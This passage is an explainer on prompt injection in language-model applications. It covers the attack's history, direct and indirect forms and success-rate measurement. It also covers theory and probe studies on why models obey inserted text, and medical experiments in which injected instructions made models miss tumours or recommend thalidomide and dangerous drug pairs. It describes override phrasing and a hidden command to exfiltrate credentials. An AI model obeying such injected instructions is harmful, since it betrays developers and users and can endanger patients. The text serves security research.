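# Prompt injection in language-model applications: overridden instructions, black-box access and repeated use

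## What prompt injection is and how it began

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, an AI system that generates text in reply to text. The attacker places instructions in the model's input, and the model follows them even though the attacker has no authority to give them. For example, if an email contains a line addressed to the assistant summarising it, the assistant may act on that line instead of including it in the summary. OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications (*LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*).

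### How an application builds its input

Someone using a chatbot types into a box, but what they type is often a small part of what the model gets. Before each answer the application assembles one long text from several places. Engineers call the text that a model can read when it produces an answer the context window. Suppose an online shop runs an assistant, and a customer asks whether a pair of boots can go back. The input might contain these parts:

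| Part of the input | What it holds here | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's standing instructions, such as its limits on refunds | The developer |
| Stored memory | A note that this customer likes short answers | The application, from earlier sessions |
| User's message | The question about the boots | The customer |
| Retrieved documents | The returns policy and some reviews of the boots | The shop, and strangers |
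| Tool results | The order record and a courier's tracking page | Other software, which may pass on anyone's text |

The developer has authority to tell the model what to do, and so does the customer, within the developer's limits. A stranger who reviewed the boots has no such authority, but the review goes into the same input as the shop's instructions. Software splits the whole text into tokens, short pieces that each correspond to a number, and the model receives them as one sequence. Modern systems add markers that label each stretch of text with a role (system, user, model or tool). These markers are also tokens in the sequence, and labeling a product review does not by itself stop the model from treating a sentence in it as an order. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) traces prompt injection to the model's processing of instructions and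 untrusted data in the same context.

Prompt injection can happen without an attacker. Simon Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025), the collected blog posts of a programmer who has followed the subject since 2022, describes a case from June 2024. Someone was building a chatbot to answer questions from the documentation of one of Willison's programs. The chatbot searched the documentation for passages similar to the question and combined them with the question in a single prompt. When asked about the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil. The search always returned the most similar passages it could find, even if they were a poor match. In this case, they came from release notes containing a sample command that asked a model to play a gerbil, and the chatbot's model treated the sample as an instruction. Willison had written the release notes and meant no harm, but he had no authority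 over the chatbot.

### The translation example

Riley Goodside posted the best-known demonstration of prompt injection, a harmless one, on Twitter in September 2022. Willison (2022) wrote it up the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. GPT-3 was then OpenAI's main language model, and developers built products on it by writing a fixed instruction and attaching whatever the user typed.

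In a translation service, the developer's part of the prompt asks for a translation from English, and the user's text follows. Willison tried this with a sentence about a dog that guards the living room against chickens, and GPT-3 translated it into Spanish. Goodside's version asked for French, but the text to be translated was an instruction to disregard the directions above and give a certain joke phrase as the translation. A working translator would have put that instruction into French like any other English sentence, but GPT-3 returned the joke phrase.

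Goodside then tried a prompt that warned the model that the text might contain directions designed to trick it, and told it to keep translating anyway. The model returned the joke phrase again. Willison also relayed a reader's report that another OpenAI model of the time followed instructions in the input field, even though it had a separate field for the instruction.

A few inputs to one model from 2022 cannot show how often this happens, but the example is useful because the only fault in it was that the model followed the wrong person's instruction. The request contained nothing dangerous that the model should have refused, and the attacker stole nothing.

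### Who attacks whom

Goodside's example is a direct injection, one typed by the person using the application. The attacker is the user, and the target is the developer, whose instructions are overridden. In an indirect injection, a third party places the text in outside content that the application later reads, and the target is usually the user. For example, if the same sentence were on a foreign web page, a traveller who asked the service to translate the page would get a false translation and might never find out. The attacker never has to open the application.

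Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and listed ways to deliver it. An attacker can leave text on a public page for a search to retrieve, email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or trick people into copying it from a website and pasting it into a chatbot. The last method is hard to classify because the user enters the text, as in a direct injection, but is also the victim, as in an indirect one.

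A jailbreak gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Many people use the term interchangeably with prompt injection, but Willison distinguished the two in March 2024. He wrote that prompt injection requires joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. Talking a bare chatbot into explaining how to make napalm is therefore a jailbreak, because there is no developer's prompt. If someone sends an email that causes an assistant to forward its owner's password resets, that is prompt injection. The attacker may have asked for nothing that safety training forbids, since forwarding email is part of an assistant's job.

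Unlike Willison, OWASP classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the input makes a model disregard its safety protocols entirely. The two overlap in practice, since a hidden instruction on a web page can also contain a jailbreak. Willison's separation is still more useful for interpreting experiments, because a model that has become better at refusing dangerous requests may be just as likely as before to follow instructions in a stranger's email, and a single figure covering both would hide that.

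People have not kept to Willison's meaning of the term. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), he blamed the name he had chosen, because people who had never heard of SQL injection, the older database attack he named it after, guessed that it meant typing a bad prompt into a chatbot. Specialists also disagree about what counts as prompt injection. Learn Prompting, a teaching site, recounts in *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* an exchange on X about an attack by Goodside that used invisible text, in which another participant questioned whether it was prompt injection at all.

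### From a private report to a research subject

Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble kept the matter private until late September. In a comment on security writer Bruce Schneier's 2022 blog post about prompt injection and extraction attacks, Cefalu said Preamble went public because the flaw was already in the news and people were using it in the wild.

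On 13 May 2022, ten days after Cefalu's report, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether services that wrap GPT-3 were open to something like SQL injection, and called it "a prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that user with coining the term, four months before he did so himself. His own post of 12 September, on Goodside's example, made the name popular. He has since said that he named the vulnerability but did not discover it.

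Jeremy McHugh, Preamble's chief executive, recalls in *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class* (2026) that he had called the flaw "command injection" in a patent application. He also recalls that attackers could gain little at the time because the models had no tools, memory or internet access. A successful injection produced a wrong label or some prohibited text. Preamble sells protection against these attacks and has an interest in being seen as first, but there is little reason to doubt McHugh's account of how little attackers could gain.

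The company's experiments came out in September 2022 in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave models 40 classification tasks and inserted an instruction to use a wrong label. They showed one case for GPT-3, in which the model rated the wrong label likelier than the right one by nearly 14%. Their success rates are for three older models that fill in a missing word, and were 42.5% for BERT and 67.5% each for RoBERTa and ALBERT. These rates are weak evidence that the models obeyed the instruction, because none of the three had been trained to follow instructions and a model that fills gaps may simply favour a word it has just read.

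In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, published in November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) tested attacks in a setting closer to real products. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples and attacked them with simple handwritten inputs. In goal hijacking, they tried to make the application print a string chosen by the attacker. In prompt leaking, they tried to make it reveal the developer's instructions. Hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time and leaking 23.6%. The most capable version of GPT-3 they tried was the easiest to hijack, while the least capable was hijacked only 13.8% of the time. Perhaps a model must be fairly good at following instructions for an attacker's instructions to work on it.

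The attackers in these earlier cases were the application's own users. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection, in which the attacker is someone other than the user. They tested it against Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search chatbot, as well as code-completion tools and test applications of their own. When a user opened Bing Chat beside a web page, invisible text on the page could affect the model. The paper also described what might follow once models had tools and memory, including theft of a user's data and injections that copy themselves into storage and return in later sessions. Its demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible on a product already in public use, but they were qualitative and did not establish how often the attacks would work.

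### Attack success rate

The usual measure of how often an attack works is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attack reaches its goal. It matters a great deal whether a figure is a share of attempts or of scenarios.

A tester might make 20 attempts in each of five scenarios, such as an assistant that reads email and another that screens job applications. If ten of the 100 attempts succeed, the success rate per attempt is 10%. The rate per scenario, meaning the share of scenarios with at least one success, depends on where those ten fall. It is 20% if all ten are in the job-application scenario and 100% if there are two in each scenario. More attempts would tend to raise the rate per scenario and leave the rate per attempt about the same. With a single attempt in each scenario the two rates are identical, which is one reason they are easy to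 confuse.

A company needs the success rate per attempt to estimate what share of hostile emails will get through, but an attacker who can keep trying cares more about the rate per scenario. For persistent attackers, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* recommends measuring the probability *p* that a given attack succeeds, together with the number of prompts needed for near-certain success, which it estimates at roughly 1/*p*. That estimate is too low because, if attempts are independent, 1/*p* is only the average number of attempts needed for a first success. At *p* = 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and reaching 99% takes 44.

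The success rate also depends on the attack. Perez and Ribeiro's 58.6% came from their best general set-up, and another wording of the same attack scored 35.7%. A success rate therefore applies to specific attacks on a specific system, under a given definition of success, and rates from different studies are seldom directly comparable.

### Three claims

Goodside's translator example shows that inserted text can override a developer's instructions. The broader claim is that this happens across many models and tasks and produces false or inappropriate output that matters to someone.

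Prompt injection is also said to resemble black-box manipulation, in which the attacker sends inputs and sees outputs but cannot see the model's internals. Goodside needed only this kind of access, though seeing the internals could still help an attacker.

The remaining claim is that the effects compound as people keep using a system. This can mean that an attacker who tries repeatedly will eventually succeed, or that one successful injection stays in the system's memory and influences later sessions. Evidence for one would not establish the other.

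## Why models obey inserted text, according to theory and internal measurements

Goodside's translator combined the developer's trusted request for a translation, *s*, with the untrusted text the user supplied, *u*. The application computed M(*s* + *u*), where M is the model and the plus sign means placing one text after the other. The developer intended *u* as material to translate, but nothing in the computation forces M to treat it that way. M produces whatever continuation of the joined text its training has made likely. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) gives the same formula for an agent that repairs software from bug reports, and notes that an attacker can put instructions in the report.

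### Two formal definitions

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, defined the attack in terms of tasks, each consisting of an instruction and some data. To do the user's target task, the application normally runs the model M on the target instruction *s* and the target data *u*, written M(*s* + *u*). The attacker uses an injected task, with its own instruction and data, to turn *u* into compromised data *u′*. The attack succeeds if M(*s* + *u′*) accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task. In their example, a hiring manager's application checks whether a CV shows three years' experience with a programming tool. An unqualified applicant, who can change the CV but not the manager's instruction or the model, adds text to the CV that makes the answer "yes".

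Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, defined the missing property itself, which requires no attacker. They treat a model *g* as having one slot for instructions and one for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a short unrelated request *x*. Put *x* in the data slot, then in the instruction slot, and compare the outputs:

sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

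D measures how much two probability distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of *s*, *d* and *x*. A model that separates the two slots should carry out *x* in one and only process it in the other, which gives a high score. A model that joins its slots receives *s* + *x* + *d* both times, so it scores zero.

Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, so the researchers checked the output for a word that was very unlikely to appear unless the model had answered the extra request. In one test, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the extra request asks what a group of crows is called, so the word is "murder". Among the cases where the word appears when the request is in the instructions, the practical score is the share where it does not appear when the request is in the data. If a model answers 80 requests in the instructions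 and 60 of those same requests in the data, it scores 20 out of 80, or 25%.

Across 9,160 cases, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, well below the older GPT-3.5 at 56.6%. The researchers suggest that more capable models can more easily do both tasks at once, which fits Perez and Ribeiro's finding that the most capable GPT-3 model was the easiest to hijack. In the crow example, GPT-4 did the target task by classifying the sentiment correctly, then did the injected task by answering the question. Liu and colleagues' definition does not quite cover this case, because it describes the injected task being done "instead of" the target task.

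These scores probably understate what the models could do, because the researchers put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message, and vendors train models to obey users. A prompt that stated which block to obey raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also generated much of the test material. Further training raised the average score of the seven other open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of authorised requests they answered fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

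The separation score also misses some failures. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes between ignoring inserted text, processing it and executing it. If a translator leaves out an inserted instruction instead of translating it, the score counts that as a success, even though the translation is incomplete. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists a precise definition of separating instructions from data as an open research question.

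### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is a language that software uses to give commands to a database. A vulnerable website that looks up customers by surname might write a command, paste in whatever the visitor typed and send the result to the database as one string. SQL has a fixed grammar in which certain punctuation ends the surname and allows a new command to begin, so a visitor who types that punctuation can add their own command.

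The usual fix is to send the command and the surname separately. The site first sends the command with a blank where the surname belongs, and the database interprets it. The site then sends the surname. Because the database has already interpreted the command, it only compares the surname with its records, whatever characters the visitor typed. Zverev and colleagues mention a similar protection in processors, which can mark regions of memory as holding data that must not run as a program.

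A chat application can also send *s* and *u* in separate fields, but the model still receives them as one sequence. Text anywhere in that sequence can act as a command. Any token, whoever wrote it, can change the probability of the tokens the model produces afterwards.

Applications also need untrusted text to have some influence. If an email moves a meeting to three o'clock, a summary of the inbox should include the new time. A user may even want the model to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps for installing a program, whereas a database never has to decide whether to follow instructions in a surname field. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore argues that a workable policy has to find new instructions in the data and decide which ones the model should follow.

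Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, compared prompt injection with several older attacks. Their comparison with SQL injection includes these points:

| | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Language | SQL | Natural language, obfuscated text, images, audio |
| Root cause | No separation between SQL code and data | No separation between instructions and user input |
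| What carries it out | Database engine | Language model |
| Outcome | Deterministic | Non-deterministic |
| Reach | The database | The whole application, including its permissions |
| Possible harm | Corrupted or stolen data | Stolen data, spyware, worms and, where the model can run commands, control of the computer |

Brodt and colleagues use the comparison to argue that the SQL injection analogy understates the damage from prompt injection, and they cite the UK National Cyber Security Centre's warning that "prompt injection is not SQL injection". The row on outcomes is more useful for understanding why models obey. Because a database treats the same string the same way every time, a tester can find a vulnerability, fix it and confirm that the fix works. But a model may ignore an injection once and obey it on the next attempt, so one failed attack is weak evidence of safety.

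### A theorem about shared representations

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out to prove that training alone cannot close the gap completely. A model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The word "answer" has the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

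error = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if representations from the two sources have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the observer is wrong 5% of the time. Developers and strangers share most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings overlap and the error cannot be zero.

This is nearly obvious for single words, but models do not process each word in isolation. Later layers combine each token with its surroundings through attention, a weighted sum of information from many positions in the text. Pant and colleagues assume an overlap for these combined representations without proving it. They then show that untrusted text enters the same sums the model uses to compute its decisions, and argue that no finite amount of training can cover the endless ways of encoding a single message.

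The theorem concerns a property called semantic-faithful control, which requires a model to make the same decisions about refusing, using tools and writing to memory when two untrusted texts mean the same thing. This is different from resisting prompt injection. A model could have the property and still obey every command in every email, however the sender encoded it. It could also ignore all commands in emails but lack the property because it refused a user's request in one spelling and granted it in another. The theorem gives reason not to expect a guarantee from this kind of architecture, but it does not predict how often attacks succeed. It also does not apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave permissions to outside software.

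Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, tested how much the missing boundary matters by modifying models so that each data token starts with a rotated version of its usual embedding. The word "answer" in an email then enters the first layer with a different embedding from "answer" in the developer's instructions, and an attacker cannot remove the difference by changing the text. After the same ordinary training, separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for standard models that had only special tokens and a prompt to mark the data. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The model still has to learn what the rotation means, and its training included no attacks, which may be why so many still worked.

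### The instruction hierarchy

Companies also train models to rank text by its role. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared this to an operating system, which reserves some operations for its core. It argued that language models were running every instruction as if it came from the core. It proposed that they defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict, with the system prompt ranked above the user and the user above text returned by a tool.

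Developers train models on examples of conflicts, such as a retrieved document that asks for something the user did not request, and reward the model for continuing with the user's task. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the original work trained three instruction levels into GPT-3.5, and it attempts five. Ordinary chat data has a similar, unintended effect. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) observes that the assistant in recorded conversations almost always does what the system prompt asks, so a model trained on them learns to give the system role more weight.

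Role labels lack the enforcement that backs an operating system's privileges. A processor blocks an ordinary program from running reserved operations, whatever the program contains. A role label is a few tokens that training has associated with more or less obedience, and other features of the text can have similar associations. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls role labels and delimiters useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary". Training a model to respect labels can also help an attacker who forges one. *When Context Gets Root* cites attacks that put imitation role markers in a tool's output to make it look more privileged.

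### Role confusion

A label could still be the strongest cue. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They examined models with public weights using probes, simple classifiers that estimate a property of a token from the model's internal state at that token.

To train the probes, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each of the role labels, which mark text as system text, the user's message, the model's reasoning, the model's answer or a tool's output. Because the passages were identical across labels, a probe could distinguish the roles only by the label's effect on the model's internal state. Training on real conversations would have been misleading, because text labelled as the user's also tends to sound like a user. For each token,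 a probe gives the probability that the model represents it as belonging to each role. The paper calls the probability for the user role "Userness".

The probes were first tested on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning scored an average of 85% on the probe for reasoning with the correct labels, 83% without any labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's. The probe had learned only from labels but responded to style, which suggests that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

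In a larger test, closer to an indirect injection, the researchers took real users' messages from 200 conversations and labelled them as tool output in four open-weight models. Userness was still 76% to 88%, compared with 84% to nearly 100% under the correct label. It should have fallen to about zero if labels determined how the models represented text.

The researchers tested whether this affected behaviour with an attack in which the inserted text imitates the style of the model's own reasoning. When they reworded the text to remove that style but keep the argument, the attack's success rate per attempt fell from 61% to 10%.

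The researchers then tested more ordinary injections against an agent running on gpt-oss-20b. The agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of credentials to an outside server. The researchers kept the wording of the command the same but placed it in 212 different frames, which attributed it to the user, to a tool or another role, or to nobody. They ran 1,000 attempts and sorted them into bands by the Userness of the command, measured before the model had generated anything. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest band and 70% in the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between.

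Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of all frames and all of the top 5% for Userness. To test whether such frames work for some other reason, with high Userness as a side effect, the researchers ran a regression that held the declared role constant. Userness still predicted success. However, they changed Userness only by changing the text, so the result does not establish how much of the effect depends on this internal quantity. The result also comes from one model, one command and ten web pages.

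Results from the same probes may explain why models sometimes stop treating system prompts as authoritative. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the input registered as system text even without a label. A correctly labelled system prompt placed 100 tokens into a conversation scored only about 5% on the system probe.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections by recognising familiar attacks, and that they do not reliably represent where text came from. Recognition can still work well against such attacks. In a separate test of 100 ordinary injections per model, gpt-oss-20b obeyed 26% and the other models obeyed at most 2%.

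### Surface cues in trained defences

Defences that depend on familiar patterns should also react to harmless text that matches those patterns. Li, Yu and colleagues tested this using only harmless prompts in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026). They compared two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, with versions trained by two published defences, StruQ and SecAlign.

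One experiment put two unrelated exam questions in a single prompt. On questions from a broad knowledge test, the original Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. The version trained with StruQ refused it 90% of the time, but refused the first only 6% of the time. Apparently the training had taught the model to reject whatever came late in a prompt. The experiment is a little harsh, because a second task added after the first resembles an injection, but someone who asks two questions has the authority to ask both.

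Words that are common in attacks also caused false alarms, mainly in external filters that screen text before it reaches the model. One of these filters, LakeraGuard, rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts with such words added. It still rejected 47.7% of the second set after the researchers removed the words, so the words explain only part of its false alarms. The trained models rejected at most 16% of the prompts with added words. The paper reports that a single trigger word raises refusals by 40 to 50% in both kinds of defence, but its figures show increases that large for only two of the five filters.

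### Detecting an injection and obeying it anyway

According to Ye and colleagues, a model obeys inserted text because it represents a stranger's text as the user's. Other measurements suggest that a model can obey an injection even when its internal state contains a clear sign of it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open-weight models to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, then tested them on attacks, tasks and system prompts not used in training. The probes scored 0.934 to 0.979 on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random injected case above a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. The probe for the largest model, Kimi-K3 (2.8 trillion parameters), scored 0.977.

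Dong and colleagues use the term "knowledge–action gap" for cases where a model recognises the risk of an injection but does not act to avoid it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites their result for the small model Qwen3-8B, based on 634 turns in which the model encountered an injection and a probe flagged it. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took an action that did nothing to avoid it.

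"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for what the probes detect. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested a standard probe for Qwen3-8B on harmless text that looked like an attack. The probe flagged 98% of these look-alikes in applications it had seen during training. A probe trained with look-alikes included flagged 6%. A high score may therefore show only that the model's internal state reflects attack-like wording.

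Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, compared five internal signals on newer Qwen and Gemma models and scored successful and failed attacks separately. Two methods designed to tell injected prompts from clean ones were better at detecting attacks that failed. The signal that best detected successful attacks was how far the model's attention had moved away from the original instruction, with an AUROC of 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma. A version of Ye and colleagues' probes scored 0.822 on Qwen and 0.802 on Gemma for successful attacks, and 0.631 and 0.757 for failed ones. This supports a link between role confusion and attack success in two more models, although the probes measured resemblance to system text rather than user text.

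Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tried to find where such information affects what a model does. They first gave models the same command after a request either to carry it out or to summarise it. Probes distinguished the two uses with an AUROC of 0.924 in one model and 0.918 in another, even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and the command's role. This is compatible with Ye and colleagues' results, because here the user stated how to treat the command, so the model did not need a role label to determine this.

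They then copied parts of one model's internal state between two runs, one with a question about the weather and the other with a request for a sum, and checked which tool the model chose. Copying the component associated with role never changed the choice at any tested layer up to 16, but changed 82% to 98% of choices in layers 18 to 22. Information that a probe can read in early layers may therefore not affect the model's action until later ones. That component probably carries more than role, though, because both runs contained ordinary user requests and so did not differ in role.

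They also copied whole internal states between agents that had obeyed an injection and agents that had resisted it. Copying states from hijacked agents into resisting ones raised the attack's success rate to 65.4%, and the reverse swap lowered it to 15.2%. These swaps changed behaviour directly, unlike Ye and colleagues' measurements of Userness. But a whole state contains everything that differed between the two runs, so the experiment cannot show that role was the cause.

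### Open weights and closed models

All these measurements need white-box access, the ability to inspect a model's weights and internal states. Ye and colleagues' main probe results come from four open models with about 20 to 120 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues studied much larger models, but their probes detect whether an injection is present, not what role the model assigns to it.

Outside researchers can observe only a closed model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues' diagnostic attack worked on OpenAI's closed GPT-5 models, and removing the imitated style made it much less effective there too. Role confusion would explain that result, but so would any other mechanism that makes a model sensitive to style. OpenAI could check for role confusion by running the same probes on its own models.

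## Experiments on false and inappropriate outputs

Measurements inside a model help explain why it follows inserted text, but they do not show how that text affects the answer. To measure the effect, researchers need to know what the answer should have been. Some use material with a known answer, such as an image of a confirmed tumour. Others run the same input with and without the inserted text and count how often the output changes. A run without the inserted text is useful in both cases, because models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them.

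Corrupted output can take at least four forms. The examples here involve an assistant that reads patient records:

| Outcome | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | The output states something untrue | A report on a scan calls a cancerous liver healthy |
| Omission | The output leaves out something the user needs | A summary of a hospital stay lists no diagnoses |
| Biased judgement | The output favours the attacker's choice among defensible options | The assistant always prefers one blood-pressure drug |
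| Inappropriate content | The output contains something it should never contain | The assistant offers a pregnant patient thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects |

One answer can belong in several rows. If the assistant also says that thalidomide is safe in pregnancy, the answer is false as well as inappropriate.

### Cancer images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether inserted instructions could make four models give false answers about images of 18 cancers that tissue examination had confirmed. The images included liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and stained tissue. The researchers asked the models to describe each image, with and without an instruction to call the organ healthy. They put the instruction in the text prompt, in the image itself or in another image shown just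 before it.

| Model | Lesions missed, clean | Lesions missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

GPT-4o missed 89% of lesions under attack and 22% without an attack. The researchers therefore calculated an attack success rate of 67%, the difference between the two. In many other studies, every bad output counts as a success, which would have given a rate of 89%.

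Instructions in the preceding image did less harm than those in the image itself or the prompt. Making the text faint, so that a person would be unlikely to notice it, barely reduced the miss rates of GPT-4o and Reka Core, but it reduced that of Claude 3 Opus from 69% to 14%, perhaps because the model could not read the text.

All four models date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to newer models. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) used 19 images from the earlier work to attack Gemma-3-27B, a newer open-weight model from Google. They measured whether a reader could detect the manipulation, not how many lesions the model missed, so their results do not show whether the miss rate has fallen.

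### Medical advice

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested advice on vaccines, diagnostic tests and drugs, using summaries of 200 real hospital notes. They ran each request normally, then again with an added instruction to discourage vaccination, order unnecessary tests or prescribe two drugs that are dangerous together. These are the shares of patients for whom two of the models made each recommendation:

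| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, attacked | Llama 3.3 70B, clean | Llama 3.3 70B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 2.5% |
| Dangerous drug pair | 1.0% | 61.2% | 3.0% | 86.0% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 36.0% | 95.5% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 90.0% | 79.5% | 98.0% |

The attacker in this study could alter the system prompt, like the maker of a custom chatbot who hides its instructions from users. Most attackers have less access. Someone who controls only a web page or an email has to overcome the model's training to favour the system prompt. The results show how much harm an instruction can do when a model obeys it, but they provide little evidence of how often a model would obey the same instruction from someone who can't alter the system prompt.

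Results without an attack also varied widely. Llama 2 70B recommended the vaccine for only 8% of patients before any attack, so the attack could not lower the figure much. PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model that was poor at following instructions, was harder to manipulate, and its rate for the dangerous drug pair rose only from 2.5% to 11.4%.

The vaccine attack was less effective against GPT-4 when the researchers switched to published case reports. The added instruction was to give reasons why a patient's current condition might lead to complications, but many case reports already described how the patient had recovered. An attack's success may therefore depend on how well the false conclusion fits the rest of the input. All the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and the later medical studies described here did not test newer models on its vaccine or test-ordering tasks.

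Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, gave the attacker less access. They simulated malicious software, such as a browser extension, that adds text to a patient's message before the model receives it. The model receives a single user message, with no role label separating the inserted text from what the patient wrote.

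Each simulated conversation had six turns. The injection came at turn 3, the main recommendation at turn 4 and follow-up advice at turn 6. Some injections promoted red ginseng for conditions such as diabetes and cancer. Others used invented research to justify more dangerous advice, such as opioids for a tension headache or thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy. The researchers ran 12 scenarios three times each on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which gave 108 attacked conversations and 108 clean ones.

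At turn 4, the models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the attacked conversations, a per-attempt success rate of 94.4%, and in four of the clean ones. Claude 3 Haiku was the only model that ever resisted, and in all three thalidomide attempts it refused to recommend the drug. The paper also gives a rate of 91.7% for the most harmful scenarios, but this figure is less reliable because it covers 36 conversations, while the paper's list of scenarios implies 45.

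At turn 6, 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%) still contained the manipulated advice. The count ranged from 14 of 36 conversations for Claude 3 Haiku to 31 of 36 for Gemini. In the opioid scenarios, some of this advice would have appeared without an attack, since the models gave mildly inappropriate advice at turn 6 in 10 of 36 clean conversations, compared with 18 of 36 attacked ones.

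Applications usually resend earlier turns to the model with each new message, so a bad recommendation at turn 4 is normally part of the input at turn 6. An injection that enters stored memory is different because it affects a new conversation.

These were small models, two of them from 2024. In October 2025 the researchers also tried the thalidomide scenario on three newer and larger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, using a revised attack that added hidden text to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini recommended the drug in all five runs with the attack, and Claude did in four of five. None recommended it without the attack. Five runs of one scenario are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but they show that the leading models of late 2025 could still give this advice.

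Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, tested 13 open-weight models, placing the injection either in the user's question or in a document supplied with it. They had a language model grade the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. To separate an attack's success from its potential to hurt a patient, they counted grades of 2 or more as successful attacks and grades of 3 or more as serious clinical harm.

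With Qwen-2.5-32B, 79.1% of direct injections succeeded and 68.7% caused serious harm. Indirect injections succeeded in 59.4% of cases but caused serious harm in only 1.6%. Across all 13 models, the rate of serious harm ranged from 64.2% to 98.5% for direct injections and from 1.6% to 64.1% for indirect ones. Many successful indirect injections changed how the answer framed or cited evidence, and the resulting treatment advice was less dangerous than it would have been after a direct injection.

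The absolute rates are probably too high, because the researchers counted an answer as harmful whenever the grading model's verdict was unreadable, which happened in 27.2% of the attacked cases across all their tests. If unreadable verdicts were more common for direct injections, they would also explain part of the difference between the two routes. Most of the models date from 2023 or 2024, and the newer ones, Google's two MedGemma models, were not clearly safer.

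### Omissions and biased advice

Omissions are harder to measure than false statements. Hauke and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B to summarise the main medical problems in 50 hospital discharge letters. They injected instructions to write a short, reassuring summary without listing diagnoses, abnormal results or medicines. In one example from the paper, the summary produced without the injection names a kidney cancer, while the one produced with it contains only general reassurance.

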